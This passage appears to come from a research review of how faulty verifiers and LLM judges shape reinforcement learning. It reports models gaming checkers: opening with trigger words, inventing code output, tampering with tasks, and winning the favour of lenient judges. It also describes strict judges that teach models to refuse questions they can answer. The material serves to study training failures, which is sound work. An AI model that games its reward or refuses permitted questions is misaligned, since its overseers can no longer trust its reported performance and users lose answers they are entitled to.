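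Random errors did little harm to this model. Systematic false rejects also did little harm, because the model could learn to avoid the layout that the checker rejected. (Random errors hurt the larger OLMo 3 7B more: its score fell from 93.5% to 80.0% when the checker rejected half of its correct answers.) Systematic false accepts were much more harmful, but the two keywords had very different effects.

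In the "Certainly" case, the model learned to open with that word and then mostly reasoned as before. Once nearly every output contained it, the checker accepted everything, so the rewards no longer differed and learning stopped at 64.3%.

With "python", the model learned to write a short program and then make up its output, since it had no way to run the code. In one example it gave −33.054 as the answer to the sum above, but the correct answer is 79.637. The checker accepted such answers every time, so training replaced a method that often worked with one that almost never did.

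To predict which outcome a trigger will cause, Egashira and colleagues define its conditional advantage as the average advantage that outputs containing the trigger would have under a perfect verifier. A positive value means outputs with the trigger are better than average. They trained separate copies of a model, each with a different three-word phrase as its trigger. The next table shows four of these phrases.

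| Phrase that guarantees acceptance | Outputs containing it at the start | Conditional advantage | True reward after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| "to the result" | 12.1% | +0.27 | 0.68 |
| "reason step by" | 12.8% | −0.13 | 0.02 |
| "add the first" | 5.1% | +0.21 | 0.72 |
| "let me verify" | 5.9% | −0.14 | 0.89 |

"To the result" tends to appear in outputs that work through the sum, so rewarding it encouraged reasonable behaviour and the model reached a plateau. "Reason step by" comes from the prompt, and the model learned to repeat the prompt instead of answering. "Let me verify" was also associated with worse answers, but it was rarer and disappeared from the model's outputs before it could do harm.

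### Why the starting error rate is a poor guide

"To the result" and "reason step by" appeared in almost the same share of outputs at the start of training, so they gave the checker similar false-accept rates. After training, one left the model at 0.68 and the other at 0.02. On a calibration set drawn before training, the two checkers would have looked about equally good.

A checker with a lower measured rate of false accepts can even produce a worse model. Egashira and colleagues compared a checker that accepted answers close to the true value on either side with checkers that accepted near misses only above it or only below it. The one-sided checkers made fewer false accepts at the start but led to worse models, probably because they taught the models to consistently overestimate or underestimate.

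False-reject rates can mislead in the other direction, by making a checker look worse for training than it turns out to be. A checker that rejected every answer in English had a false-reject rate of nearly 100% at first and a J close to zero. Qwen learned to answer in Chinese, so the rate fell, and training recovered after a delay.

In all these cases, the error rates are averages over the model's current outputs, which change during training. Suppose a model is right 20% of the time and a tenth of its outputs contain a phrase that the judge always accepts. An output with the phrase always earns a reward, while one without it has only a 20% chance. Training therefore makes the phrase more common, and the false-accept rate rises from about 10% towards 100%. Rad and colleagues' formula still gives the direction of learning at each moment if the error rates are up to date, but a J measured at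 the start is a poor guide to where training will end.

Whether the model finds a weakness depends on how often it produces the trigger by chance and how reliably the trigger works. When the checker accepted outputs containing "python" only half the time, the model no longer exploited the word and learned almost normally. Gupta and Joshi cite an experiment that planted eight biases in judges. The models found six of them, after 68 to 478 steps.

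### Evidence from real judges

Plesner and colleagues replaced the unit tests with a language model that read each program and predicted which tests it would pass. Both judges, Qwen3 30B-A3B and the smaller Qwen3 4B, correctly identified over 90% of passing results, but the 4B judge had a higher ratio of false passes to true passes. With the 30B-A3B judge, the trained model's true score peaked at 0.871 and ended at 0.869, close to clean training. With the 4B judge, it peaked early at 0.704 and then fell to 0.652, while the judge's scores kept rising.

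We would expect that pattern if the model had learned to get the smaller judge's approval. But the experiment had only one run with each judge, and each judge graded a different model's programs as training went on, so we can't tell which difference between the judges mattered.

*VerifyBench* (Yan, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) tested judges on 2,000 human-labeled answers, half of them correct, and gave the judges the reference answers. Gupta and Joshi report that training with such judges left models worse than before if the judge's accuracy was 81% or less, and improved them if it was 92% or more.

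On a test set that is half correct, 81% accuracy means a J of about 0.62, slightly better than the imaginary judge. If the errors were random, a model should still learn from such a judge, only more slowly. When random flips gave a J of 0.6, Plesner and colleagues' model did learn, and lost less than a point. The harm from real judges of similar accuracy therefore suggests that their errors follow patterns a model can learn. The judges may also have been less accurate on the trained model's answers than on the test set.

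Some real judges cause training to collapse completely. Gupta and Joshi trained a model with a judge that tended to approve standard openings, and 94% of the model's outputs turned into the words "Thought Process:". With another judge, 5 of 10 training runs on maths problems collapsed, mostly to empty answers. The failure can also come late. A judge that Huang and colleagues had fine-tuned to check maths answers worked until about step 450, when its rewards began to rise without any matching improvement in the true reward.

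### Judges that grade against a rubric

Judges that score answers against a list of criteria have the same problem. In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct to answer medical and science questions, with either GPT-4o-mini or the stronger GPT-OSS-120B as the judge. Every 25 steps, they looked at the criteria the judge had newly credited since the last check. They counted a credit as wrong if three leading models from different companies all rejected it.

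| Judge and subject | Wrong share of new credits, start | Wrong share of new credits, end |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini, medicine | 39% | 65% |
| GPT-4o-mini, science | 63% | 75% |
| GPT-OSS-120B, medicine | 15–21% throughout | No upward trend |
| GPT-OSS-120B, science | 19–28% throughout | No upward trend |

These shares are much higher than the judge's error rate before training, when GPT-4o-mini disagreed with the majority of the three models on 17% of medical criteria. New credits are verdicts that training has just changed, so they show what the model is learning to do. Some increase would be natural even without exploitation, because the model satisfies the easy criteria first and the remaining credits are more likely to be mistakes. But the same increase should then have appeared with the stronger judge, and it didn't.

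The three models may share blind spots, so they aren't a trusted label, but results on HealthBench, an outside medical benchmark, support them. The model trained with GPT-4o-mini peaked there at step 200 and had lost a quarter of its gain by step 450, while the model trained with GPT-OSS-120B was still improving at the end.

Most of the wrong credits were ordinary leniency. The judge accepted an answer that met only part of a criterion, inferred a claim that the answer never made, or gave credit for an answer that was only on the right general topic. GPT-4o-mini made about seven times as many such mistakes as GPT-OSS-120B, but the mix of types was almost the same. That mix also hardly changed during training, so the model being trained seems to have caused more of the same mistakes without finding new kinds to exploit.

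A more accurate judge doesn't make up for criteria that leave something out. Even with GPT-OSS-120B as the judge during training, models that judged the answers without the rubric preferred the ones the model gave before training. The trained model covered more of the points in the rubric, but its answers were less accurate, less concise and less relevant.

### Test suites that leak without doing much harm

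False accepts from a real verifier don't always damage training. Zhang trained a 1.5-billion-parameter coding model on 250 MBPP tasks, using either the original tests or the much larger extended set as the reward. Each setup had five runs of 400 steps. The original tests gave 8.4 points more reward during training. On new tasks, however, the model trained with the extended tests was only 0.2 points better, and a gap of more than 0.75 points was unlikely.

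The model also didn't learn to produce more false accepts, which stayed at about 15% of the programs that the original tests accepted. Untrained models made the same mistakes, and on the task with the most persistent false accepts, all 55 truly wrong programs differed from one another. Training preserved existing mistakes but didn't make any particular one more common.

GRPO's formula explains part of this. If a group contains both correct programs and false accepts, they all get the same reward, so training doesn't favour the wrong ones over the right ones. Training reinforces only wrong programs when every accepted program is wrong, which happened in about 12% of the groups with any accepted program. The weakness also differs from task to task, so a wrong program that passes three tests for one task doesn't help with another, whereas "Certainly" works on every task.

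This result is limited because only about half of the false accepts were truly wrong, and the models were small and trained briefly. In *ARCTIC-SWE*, where a larger model repaired real software, replacing loose tests with stronger ones did improve results. A capable model on longer tasks may have more ways to benefit from weak tests.

### Correcting for known error rates

If a team knows its judge's two error rates, it can adjust the rewards. Cai and colleagues' "backward" correction replaces each verdict v, which is 1 or 0, with

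(v − FPR) / J

This is the Rogan–Gladen formula applied to a single verdict. For the imaginary judge, an acceptance becomes a reward of 1.17 and a rejection becomes −0.5. A correct answer then gets an average reward of 0.9 × 1.17 − 0.1 × 0.5 = 1, and a wrong one gets 0.3 × 1.17 − 0.7 × 0.5 = 0, just as with a perfect verifier. Individual rewards become noisier as J falls, because the formula divides by J.

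In GRPO, the adjustment would have no effect if the team applied it to the raw rewards, because GRPO subtracts the group's average and divides by its standard deviation. This normalization would give 1.17 and −0.5 the same advantages as 1 and 0. Gupta and Joshi note that researchers therefore apply such corrections after normalization. Egashira and colleagues point out that the correction then amounts to a change in the learning rate, which makes sense if random errors mainly slow training down.

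A second, "forward" correction needs only the false-reject rate. Cai and colleagues estimated this rate during training by sending about a tenth of a rule's rejections to a small judge. When the rule's false rejects depended on the format of the answer, the correction raised the model's score from 20.4 to 31.2. With real verifiers, the gain was 1.2 to 2.8 points. A similar method, which estimated the error rates from a labelled calibration set, raised mathematics scores by up to 6.7 points.

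Zhu and Kang tested the forward correction on data in which half of the answer keys were wrong, and gave it the true error rates. Neither it nor four other methods meant to stabilize training consistently beat ordinary GRPO. All of them scored 3.1 to 7.3 points below training on clean data. On the database queries, the corrected models scored 5.1 to 16.3 points below models trained on clean data.

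The correction fails because it relies on average rates. On a question with a wrong key, J is negative and training pushes the model towards the wrong answer. An adjustment based on the average over all questions can make that push larger or smaller, but it can't reverse it on only the questions with wrong keys. Fixing the keys was the only remedy that worked in Zhu and Kang's experiments. When a model learns to trigger false accepts, the rates change during training. Gupta and Joshi found no study that had tested either correction on false accepts of this kind.

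Occasional use of a trusted verifier may help more. Egashira and colleagues used a perfect checker for some training steps and the faulty one for the rest. Using the perfect checker for one step in ten was enough to turn most plateaus into delays, but preventing the collapse caused by "python" required it for one step in two. The models usually kept using the trigger but learned to combine it with correct reasoning. The faulty checker then accepted everything, so its rewards gave no training signal and all further learning came from the perfect steps. The coding team has unit tests for a tenth of its tasks and could try the same approach, but if it trains on those tasks, it will need other tasks with unit tests to measure its judge.

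## Which judge errors carry over to new questions?

A trigger such as "Certainly" works on any question, but many judge errors concern only one wrong answer or one topic. Yue and Vance (2026), in *Blind Spots Travel, Knowledge Stays Home*, measured how far such errors spread. In 814 training runs, they taught two small models to answer factual questions or say "I don't know". The graders included an answer key, several LLM judges, and rules with errors planted by hand.

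### How a strict judge teaches a model to abstain

The models, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B, answered from memory. Each run trained on 750 questions from one of three trivia datasets and tested on about 750 others. The reward was 1 if the grader accepted the answer, 0 if it didn't, and always 0.5 for "I don't know". Answering therefore had a higher expected reward than "I don't know" only if the grader would accept the answer more than half the time. Training used GRPO for 120 steps, with a penalty for moving away from the starting model.

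Most of the judges saw no reference answer. Each gave a probability that the answer was correct and accepted it if that probability was above a threshold. At a threshold of 0.5, the Qwen3.5-9B judge accepted 80% of Llama's answers on the PopQA dataset, including about half of the wrong ones, and Llama then learned to answer almost every question.

Yue and Vance raised the threshold to teach the models to abstain. At the strictest setting, each judge accepted only about 35% of the untrained model's answers. For the Qwen3.5 judge and Llama, that threshold was 0.982. The judge rejected "Rome" as the capital of the Roman Republic because it gave the answer a probability of only 0.96.

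A grader this strict must reject many correct answers, even if every answer it accepts is correct. About 83% of Llama's answers were correct, so a grader that accepts 37% of all the answers must reject at least 1 − 0.37/0.83, or about 55%, of the correct ones. The Qwen3.5 judge rejected 56%, close to this minimum. The threshold set this rate, so the judge's probabilities affected only which correct answers it rejected.

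Suppose Llama answers "Rome" in seven of eight attempts and "I don't know" in the eighth, and the judge rejects "Rome". Under GRPO's formula, the refusal gets an advantage of +2.65 and each correct answer gets −0.38. Training then makes Llama more likely to refuse a question it can answer.

### Errors about single answers

When a judge accepts a wrong answer, the model tends to memorise it for that question only. On training questions, each judge accepted its own model's wrong answers 34 percentage points more often than the other judges did. On new questions the difference was 3 points, so about 9% of the effect carried over (95% interval 4% to 14%).

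A planted error gave the same result. Yue and Vance used a hash, a calculation that turns any text into an effectively random number, to pick 35% of all wrong question–answer pairs, and built a grader that always accepted those pairs. After training, the grader accepted 83% to 85% of the models' wrong answers on training questions but only 35% to 36% on new ones, the rate expected by chance. The memorised answers were mostly ones the models had already given occasionally. The models memorised them when they saw the same question again, so using more questions with fewer repeats should limit this kind of damage.

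Lenient judges still did some harm on new questions. After training with the Qwen3.5 judge at a threshold of 0.5, Llama gave 18 wrong answers per 100 new questions, compared with 11 after training with the answer key, because it hadn't learned to abstain.

A grader's correct knowledge hardly carried over to new questions. Yue and Vance compared each trained model with a simple rule applied to the untrained one. They sampled 32 answers to each question from the untrained model. The rule abstained on the questions where the fewest samples agreed, and it abstained as often as the trained model did. On a scale from 0 to 100, models trained with the answer key scored 0.8 points lower than the rule. Models trained with Claude Sonnet 5.5, a much stronger judge, scored 0.3 points higher than the rule, and models whose judge saw the reference answers scored 1.0 points higher, but the intervals for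 these last two differences include zero.

Per 100 new questions, training with these three graders led the models to correct 1.5 to 2.0 wrong answers and to replace 1.1 to 1.5 right answers with wrong ones. Models trained on their own most common answers, without any outside knowledge, also changed some answers. Compared with those models, the ones trained with knowledgeable graders gained a net 0.4 to 1.2 correct answers per 100 questions. A reward can only reinforce answers the model already gives, and the right answer to one trivia question rarely helps with another.

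Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Strong yet Controllable LLM Abstention without Learning to Abstain*, support half of this finding. They studied TruthRL, a method that trains models to abstain. On average, the original model had wrongly answered about 84% of the questions that the trained model left unanswered. The original model did equally well at the same abstention rate when it used a good measure of its own uncertainty. But TruthRL also improved the answers, with a net gain of about five correct answers per 100 questions answered. Yue and Vance's short training and strong penalty may therefore have limited what their models could learn. Their models changed 8% to 17% of their answers to new questions with the penalty and 22% to 94% without it.

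Wrong answers can spread to new questions if they share a style that judges accept. In *More Convincing, Not More Correct*, Zhou (2026) trained a 4-billion-parameter model on its own verdicts about its answers to grade-school maths problems, in a format that suppressed its reasoning. On the full test set, the share of wrong answers that the model accepted as judge rose from 65% to 91%, while its accuracy stayed at about 20%. Judges from other model families also accepted more of the wrong answers. If the training used other questions, memorised answers can't explain these increases. The accepted wrong answers were short and well formed but contained faulty arithmetic, so the model probably learned a style that makes wrong answers convincing on many questions.

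### Errors about a kind of question

Before training, Llama named Rome as the capital of the Roman Empire in all 32 samples. After training with the Qwen3.5 judge at its strictest threshold, it answered "I don't know". Yue and Vance then asked it for the capitals of 270 former states, such as Yugoslavia and the Ottoman Empire, none of which were in its training questions. Llama could name 187 of these capitals before training, but afterwards it refused to give 98% of them. It could also name all 65 present-day capitals in the test before training, and it refused to give only 1% of those afterwards.

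The training set contained 17 questions about capitals of former states. Llama answered 12 correctly, and the judge rejected 11 of those 12 answers.

A strict grader that didn't single out former states would also have made Llama refuse many of these capitals. When Yue and Vance trained it with the answer key and added enough random rejections to make it abstain equally often, it refused about half of them. To isolate the effect of the 12 verdicts, they copied a judge's rejections into a fixed grader and changed only those 12 by hand. The strict version copied the Mistral-Nemo judge at its strictest threshold. The lenient version copied the Qwen3.5 judge at a threshold where it accepted as many answers as the answer key did. The table shows the share of known former-state capitals that Llama then refused.

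| Correct answers rejected, out of 12 | Strict grader | Lenient grader |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 31% | 5% |
| 4 | 85% | Not tested |
| 8 | 91% | Not tested |
| 12 | 97% | 90% |

With the lenient grader, the three runs that had all 12 answers accepted lost 0% to 13% of the capitals, and the three that had all 12 rejected lost 79% to 100%. The strict grader's results varied more between runs, and the 31% is the average of two runs, at 9% and 54%. Qwen2.5 showed the same pattern less sharply, losing 15% with none rejected and 76% with all 12 rejected.

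The trained model can be more extreme than its judge. At its strictest threshold, a judge based on OLMo-2 rejected 84% of Llama's correct answers about former states and 46% of those about present-day ones. After training with this judge, Llama refused 89% of questions about former states and 5% of those about present-day ones, which is close to a rule of refusing the first group and answering the second. A judge's error rate on a topic is therefore a poor estimate of how much the model will lose there.

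Llama could still name most of the former-state capitals it refused to give after training with the Qwen3.5 judge. When Yue and Vance blocked "I don't know" and similar replies, it answered 94% of those questions correctly.

The loss extended beyond capitals. Llama models trained with strict judges refused to answer 83% of the new "In what country is X?" questions that the untrained model had answered correctly almost every time. Models trained with equally strict random rejections refused 42%, and those trained with the answer key refused 3%.

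Yue and Vance summarise how far different errors spread by dividing an error's effect on new questions by its effect on training questions.

| Error in the grader | Share of the effect that reaches new questions |
|---|---|
| Accepts wrong answers picked by a hash | 1% |
| Rejects correct answers on a random half of the questions of every type | 4% |
| Accepts wrong answers that other judges reject | 9% |
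| Rejects the correct answers that a strict judge rejects | 17–27% |
| Accepts long wrong answers | 67% |
| Rejects most correct answers on eight types of question | 77–87% |

The judge errors that carry over follow a pattern the model can recognise in a new question or in its own answer. For example, a model can tell that a question is about a former state, but it can't compute a hash. The type of error seems to matter less, because a direct test found no clear sign that false rejects spread further than false accepts.

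### Why overall figures and votes miss the loss

Llama knew only 11 former-state capitals among the 750 ordinary test questions. If it refused all 11, its abstention rate would rise by about 1.5 points, which is easy to miss. In the lenient experiment, the models with the 12 answers accepted abstained on 8% of the test questions and those with them rejected abstained on 6%, the opposite of the expected direction. The average reward did fall, from 74.1 to 71.4, but 11 extra refusals would account for only about 0.7 points of the drop.

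A strict judge also doesn't cause more refusals in total than a grader that rejects correct answers at random. At the same abstention rate, models trained with strict judges withheld answers they knew on 25.5 of every 100 new questions, compared with 26.6 for models trained with random rejections. With strict judges, the refusals were concentrated on certain kinds of question, which a single accuracy or abstention figure can't show.

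A majority vote didn't help, because the judges tended to reject the same correct answers. When one of the four main judges rejected a correct answer on PopQA, at least two of the other three also rejected it 76% to 88% of the time. Yue and Vance trained two models with a majority vote of five judges, set to accept 35% of answers. The vote rejected 11 of the 12 former-state answers for one model and 10 for the other, and training removed 85% and 95% of the known capitals, respectively.

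The vote was better than its members at telling right answers from wrong ones, so a more lenient vote might have done less harm. When set to accept as many wrong answers as single judges did at a middle threshold, the vote rejected only two and four of the 12, while the single judges rejected four to eight. Yue and Vance didn't train a model with this more lenient vote.

An answer key can cause a similar loss. On NQ-open, another dataset, the key rejected 37% to 39% of the correct answers because its lists of accepted wordings were too short. These false rejects fell on all kinds of questions, and the models learned to refuse in general. Llama abstained on 70% of new questions and ended up slightly worse than before training. Four of six Qwen2.5 runs answered "I don't know" to everything. With that reply blocked, those four runs still got only 4% of new questions right, compared with 26%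 for the untrained model.

Yue and Vance's alternative uses neither labels nor a judge. If at least 20 of the untrained model's 32 samples agree on an answer, that answer becomes the key. Otherwise, only "I don't know" earns a reward. This earned an average of 0.2 points less than training with the answer key, and the models lost only 9% and 11% of the former-state capitals they had known. It worked badly for Qwen2.5 on TriviaQA, where the model was so overconfident that 29 of 32 samples had to agree before its answers were right half the time. A team therefore needs some labels to choose the cutoff.

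Teams that keep using the judge can check for problems before training by taking the answers that the untrained model gives consistently and counting how many the judge rejects for each kind of question. At the strictest threshold, Llama later tended to refuse the kinds of question with more rejections more often (a rank correlation of 0.65 across ten kinds). At the more lenient threshold that matched the answer key, the correlation was only 0.14.

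### How far these results apply

Most teams wouldn't choose the strictest threshold, but some judges caused large losses at the lenient one too. With the lenient threshold, Llama lost 42% of the former-state capitals under the Qwen3.5 judge and 38% under Mistral-Nemo, but 7% under OLMo-2 and 3% under a Gemma judge. Losses also varied widely between runs with the same judge, from 10% to 68% for Qwen3.5, so a team that trained once could see either a small loss or a severe one.

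All the main runs used short factual questions, models of 7 to 8 billion parameters, and LoRA, which trains a small set of added weights and leaves the original ones fixed. Doubts about kinds of question also spread in three smaller models, but less strongly. Both categories that the models lost come from the same dataset. Yue and Vance considered a second task, in which models could refuse open-ended requests, but trained no models on it because the judges' rejections didn't cluster by category.

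The runs also all used reinforcement learning with a reward for refusing. If a judge only filters data for imitation, its false rejects remove the correct answers about former states but don't teach the model to refuse those questions. But some pipelines replace answers marked wrong with "I don't know" before fine-tuning. If a judge did the marking, 11 false rejects would become 11 examples of refusing, which might well have the same effect.

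### Style that spreads

The form of an answer spreads easily because it doesn't depend on the question. When Yue and Vance's grader accepted most wrong answers of five words or more, long answers spread to new questions in all eight runs. Longer answers can also improve accuracy. After training with the OLMo-2 judge, Llama answered NQ-open questions in full sentences, about twice as long as its earlier answers. Of the questions it had previously got wrong and still answered, it now got about a third right, compared with 12% after training with the answer key. Some of these may reflect generous marking, but most of the 14 answers Yue and Vance read were real corrections.

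OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) describes a stylistic preference that spread in commercial models. The reward for training ChatGPT's optional "Nerdy" personality tended to favour answers that mentioned goblins or gremlins. The personality produced only 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses but two thirds of its mentions of goblins. But during training, mentions rose by nearly the same proportion with and without the Nerdy prompt, even though the reward applied only with it.

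OpenAI also found many examples with these words in the fine-tuning data for GPT-5.5, and believes that reusing model-written outputs reinforced the habit. GPT-5.5 mentioned the creatures more often than its predecessor, even though it never launched with the Nerdy personality. But its training began before OpenAI found the cause, so we can't tell how much of this came from reused outputs and how much from the reward.

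### Exploits and hidden traits in accepted data

A few accepted examples can also teach a model to exploit its grader. In *Countdown-Code* (Khalifa, Khan and colleagues, 2026), a model could pass an automatic check either by solving an arithmetic puzzle or by tampering with the task. The researchers collected solutions from a stronger model and kept the 15,599 that passed the check. About 1.2% of these, fewer than 200, had passed by tampering.

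They fine-tuned models on this data and then used reinforcement learning with the same check as the reward. Six of the models hadn't exploited the check without this fine-tuning. By Gupta and Joshi's count, two of the six now did so heavily, and the other four did so little or not at all. In those two, exploits peaked at 80% to 90% of outputs.

The filtered data had a precision of almost 99%, and right after fine-tuning the models exploited the check very rarely. The harm came later, when reinforcement learning rewarded a method that the exploiting examples had introduced. These few errors therefore did more harm than the nearly proportional rule from the program-writing experiment implies. For one of the two affected models, Khalifa and colleagues used the true label to remove the exploiting examples before fine-tuning. Exploitation then stayed near zero, and the model solved more puzzles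 than with any other remedy they tried.

Even a filter that makes no mistakes about content may let a trait through. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (Nief, Fu and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment in which Cloud and colleagues (2025) told a "teacher" model to love cats and had it continue lists of numbers. A filter removed anything that wasn't a correctly formatted number. A second model trained on the remaining lists sometimes named cats as its favourite animal, although no list mentioned them. Cloud and colleagues called this effect subliminal learning. A judge reading the lists one at a time would have no obvious reason to reject any of them.

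Later work suggests that the effect is fragile, at least in open models. Nief and colleagues found that it depended on how many weights LoRA trained, and that it disappeared when they trained all of the model's weights. It also usually needed the same system prompt (the model's standing instructions) in training and testing. A model trained on numbers from a teacher model with a preference for wolves mentioned wolves in up to 50% of its answers with the training prompt, but in only about 13% with an empty one, compared with 9% before training.

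The title of their paper is stronger than this evidence supports. Cloud and colleagues found the strongest and most consistent effects in OpenAI's models. They trained those models through a service whose method isn't public, so nobody outside OpenAI can check whether LoRA was responsible.

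## What happens when the loop repeats?

A habit that a model picks up from accepted data also appears in the outputs it writes for the next round. Repeating the cycle of writing, judging and training can therefore build on the judge's mistakes as well as its correct verdicts.

### Two idealised loops

Suppose each round's model reproduces the previous round's accepted data in the same proportions, and the imaginary judge then filters the model's outputs again. If the judge's errors are random, each round multiplies the odds that an output is correct by TPR/FPR, which is 3 for this judge. The share of correct outputs rises from 30% to 56% after one round, 79% after two and 92% after three.

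Now suppose the judge starts with the same error rates, but its false accepts follow a pattern. It always accepts one kind of wrong answer, which makes up 10% of outputs, and it accepts 18.3% of the other wrong answers, which make up 60% of outputs. Overall, it still accepts 30% of wrong answers at the start. The last three columns of the table show this second loop.

| Round | Correct, random errors | Correct, one favoured error | Favoured error's share | Judge's false-accept rate |
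|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 30% | 30% | 10% | 30% |
| 1 | 56% | 56% | 21% | 57% |
| 2 | 79% | 67% | 28% | 86% |
| 3 | 92% | 68% | 31% | 97% |
| 4 | 97% | 66% | 34% | 99% |

After one round, the two loops have the same share of correct outputs, so measuring precision then would show no difference. The judge in the second loop stays the same, but its false-accept rate climbs because the favoured error replaces the other mistakes. When that rate passes 90%, the judge accepts a larger share of wrong answers than of correct ones, J becomes negative, and the correct share of outputs starts to fall. By round 11, the favoured error outnumbers the correct answers. The judge's pass rate could easily be mistaken for progress, since it rises from 48% in the first round to 92% in the fourth.

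The decline also depends on the judge's false rejects, which remove a tenth of the correct answers every round. If the judge accepted every correct answer, the correct share would level off at 75%.

This simplified illustration assumes that the judge never changes, that each round trains only on the latest accepted outputs, and that the model copies them perfectly and writes nothing new. Real models copy imperfectly and generalise. With perfect copying, a perfect check would produce a perfect model in one round. But after three rounds of training with the strict check on computer games, most of the model's games still failed to launch cleanly.

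### Where a biased verifier leads

Model collapse is the decline of a model that trains repeatedly on its own outputs. In *Escaping Model Collapse via Synthetic Data Verification*, Yi, Liu and colleagues (2025) worked out mathematically when a verifier can prevent it. They used linear regression, which predicts a number as a weighted sum of inputs. The model first estimates the weights from real data. In each round, it generates examples from its estimate, a verifier accepts or rejects each one, and the model re-estimates the weights from only the accepted examples.

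The verifier has its own belief about the weights, which consists of a central guess θ_c and a margin r around it. It accepts an example if

|y − x·θ_c| ≤ r‖x‖ + σ_c

Here x·θ_c is the value the central guess predicts, ‖x‖ is the length of the input vector, and σ_c allows for noise. The verifier's bias is the distance between θ_c and the true weights.

Filtering can help at first even if the verifier is biased. The first estimate is wrong partly because the real sample was small, and rejecting implausible examples corrects some of that error. But filtering also pulls the estimate towards the verifier's central guess. One round improves the model if the correction outweighs the harm from this pull and the verifier accepts enough examples.

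Over many rounds, the estimate converges to the verifier's central guess, θ_c. Yi and colleagues prove that its expected squared distance from θ_c shrinks by a constant factor each round, apart from sampling noise, which disappears if the number of accepted examples keeps growing. Suppose a single weight has a true value of 10, the first estimate is 8, and the verifier's guess is 11. If each round halves the distance to 11, the next estimates are 9.5, 10.25, 10.6 and 10.8. The error falls from 2 to 0.25 in two rounds, then grows towards 1. If the guess were 13, the error would eventually approach 3, which is worse than at the start. A stricter verifier speeds up convergence but doesn't change the final estimate.

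The proof assumes that the true weights lie within the verifier's margin and that each round has the same number of accepted examples along each of a fixed set of input directions. Yi and colleagues acknowledge that there may be no single true model to recover for language.

Their experiments fit the theory. An image generator trained on only 500 handwritten digits went through 40 rounds, keeping the 10% of its images that a classifier rated most realistic. It reached 21.2 on FID, a measure of distance from real images, close to the 17.6 of a generator trained on 60,000 real images. But the best classifier had trained on all 60,000, so the loop was passing on what the classifier had learned from them. With classifiers trained on fewer images, the generator stopped improving early or got worse.

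An earlier paper, *Beyond Model Collapse* by Feng and colleagues (2024), predicts an abrupt change rather than a gradual one. As Yi and colleagues describe it, the theory covers linear classifiers trained on yes-or-no labels with random mistakes, and accuracy jumps from complete failure to perfection at a threshold. A threshold makes sense because random mistakes cancel out in a large sample if most labels are right, although mistakes that follow a pattern don't. The imaginary judge raises the share of correct labels from 30% to 56%, which would take a classifier trained on labels with random mistakes from failure to success.

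### When new discoveries run out

Some loops search for new results, such as proofs or molecules, and add everything the verifier accepts to a growing archive. Avestimehr, Duffy and Médard (2026), in *NOVA*, show that such an archive can fill up with errors even if the verifier stays equally accurate. A correct result is a discovery only the first time, so discoveries become rarer as the easy ones run out. If a share M of the candidates is both correct and new, and a share U is wrong, the ratio of wrong additions to new correct ones is about

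FPR·U / (TPR·M)

Suppose the hypothetical judge checks candidates in every round, and 70% of them are always wrong. When all the correct candidates are new, 44% of the additions are wrong. That share rises to 89% when only 3% of candidates are both new and correct, and to 99% when only 0.3% are. To keep wrong additions below half when 3% of candidates are new and correct, the judge's false-accept rate would have to be below 3.9%.

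Avestimehr and colleagues call this the contamination trap. They assume the candidates and verdicts are independent and that few discoveries repeat within a batch. They also count a wrong item every time the verifier accepts it, so removing duplicates would help if the model kept writing the same wrong items. The trap doesn't arise if wrong candidates become rarer as quickly as new correct ones, or if the verifier never accepts a wrong candidate. It matters less to a team that only wants more examples of problems its model can already solve, because repeated correct answers are still useful for training.

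A loop can also stop exploring, however accurate its verifier is. In the simplified model of retraining in *NOVA*, results in the archive become more likely each round. The probability of an undiscovered result shrinks exponentially relative to that of archived results, so the loop may never find it. Pulling every round's model back towards a fixed starting point, for example by mixing in original data, prevents this but doesn't remove wrong items from the archive.

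### A fixed judge and an improving model

In the second idealised loop, the judge's false-accept rate rose because the model repeated one error. It could also rise if the model improves and its remaining mistakes become harder to spot. In support, Gupta and Joshi cite *Variation in Verification*, which found that one judge caught 68% of a weak model's wrong answers but 17% of a much stronger model's. This compares two models, so it only suggests what might happen to one model over many rounds.

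A change of that size would make the judge almost useless as a filter. Even if it accepted every correct answer, filtering would multiply the odds that an answer is correct by 3.1 for the weaker model and by only 1.2 for the stronger one. A stronger judge may not help much. When Zhou and colleagues filtered strong models' maths answers, GPT-4o and the much smaller Qwen2.5-7B gave similar gains of about 10 points at most.

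Teams often give an improving model harder questions, which also increases false rejects. Gupta and Joshi report from the same study that judges without reference answers rejected 0.6% of correct answers on the easiest quarter of problems and 49% on the hardest. For judges that do see reference answers, Gupta and Joshi treat drift during training as a hypothesis.

A team could retrain the judge between rounds, but it would need trustworthy verdicts to train it on. In *Self-Improving VLM Judges Without Human Annotations*, Lin, Hu and colleagues (2025) generated their own verdicts to train a judge that compares answers about images. They paired a model's answer with a similar one into which the model had inserted an error, then had the judge pick the better answer. For questions with short answers, they paired the model's most common answer with a different one. They kept only the verdicts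 that picked the intended answer and trained the judge on the reasoning behind them.

The judge started at 38% accuracy on VL-RewardBench, a test of such judges, and scored 45%, 52%, 49% and 54% over the next four rounds. The intended answers kept the loop from simply reinforcing the judge's opinions. But random guessing between two answers scores about 50%, and inserted errors may be easier to spot than the mistakes of a stronger model.

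### Models that grade themselves

The verdict can also come from the model's own outputs. In *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?*, He, Zuo and colleagues (2026) tested several rewards that work this way. (They are a different team from the one behind *HARDTESTGEN*.) In the main one, the model answers a maths question several times, and its most common answer serves as the answer key.

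This works surprisingly well at first. Gupta and Joshi cite an experiment in which only 37% of the majority answers were correct at the start of training, but 92% of the rewards were correct. When the majority was wrong, most of the other wrong answers didn't match it, so they correctly received no reward. But training makes the model's answers more alike. Once they all agree, every answer gets the reward, and the share of correct rewards drops to the share of correct majority answers.

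He et al. trained Qwen3-1.7B-Base on about 17,000 problems. At first, the model matched or outperformed a copy trained with the true answers, but then its accuracy fell while its reward kept rising. Gupta and Joshi report that in one such run, the share of correct rewards fell from about 0.80 to 0.48 within about 260 steps. He et al. tuned the settings of five self-generated rewards, but training collapsed by about 1,000 steps even with the most stable settings. Some rewards for confidence failed differently, by encouraging very short answers or repetitive text.

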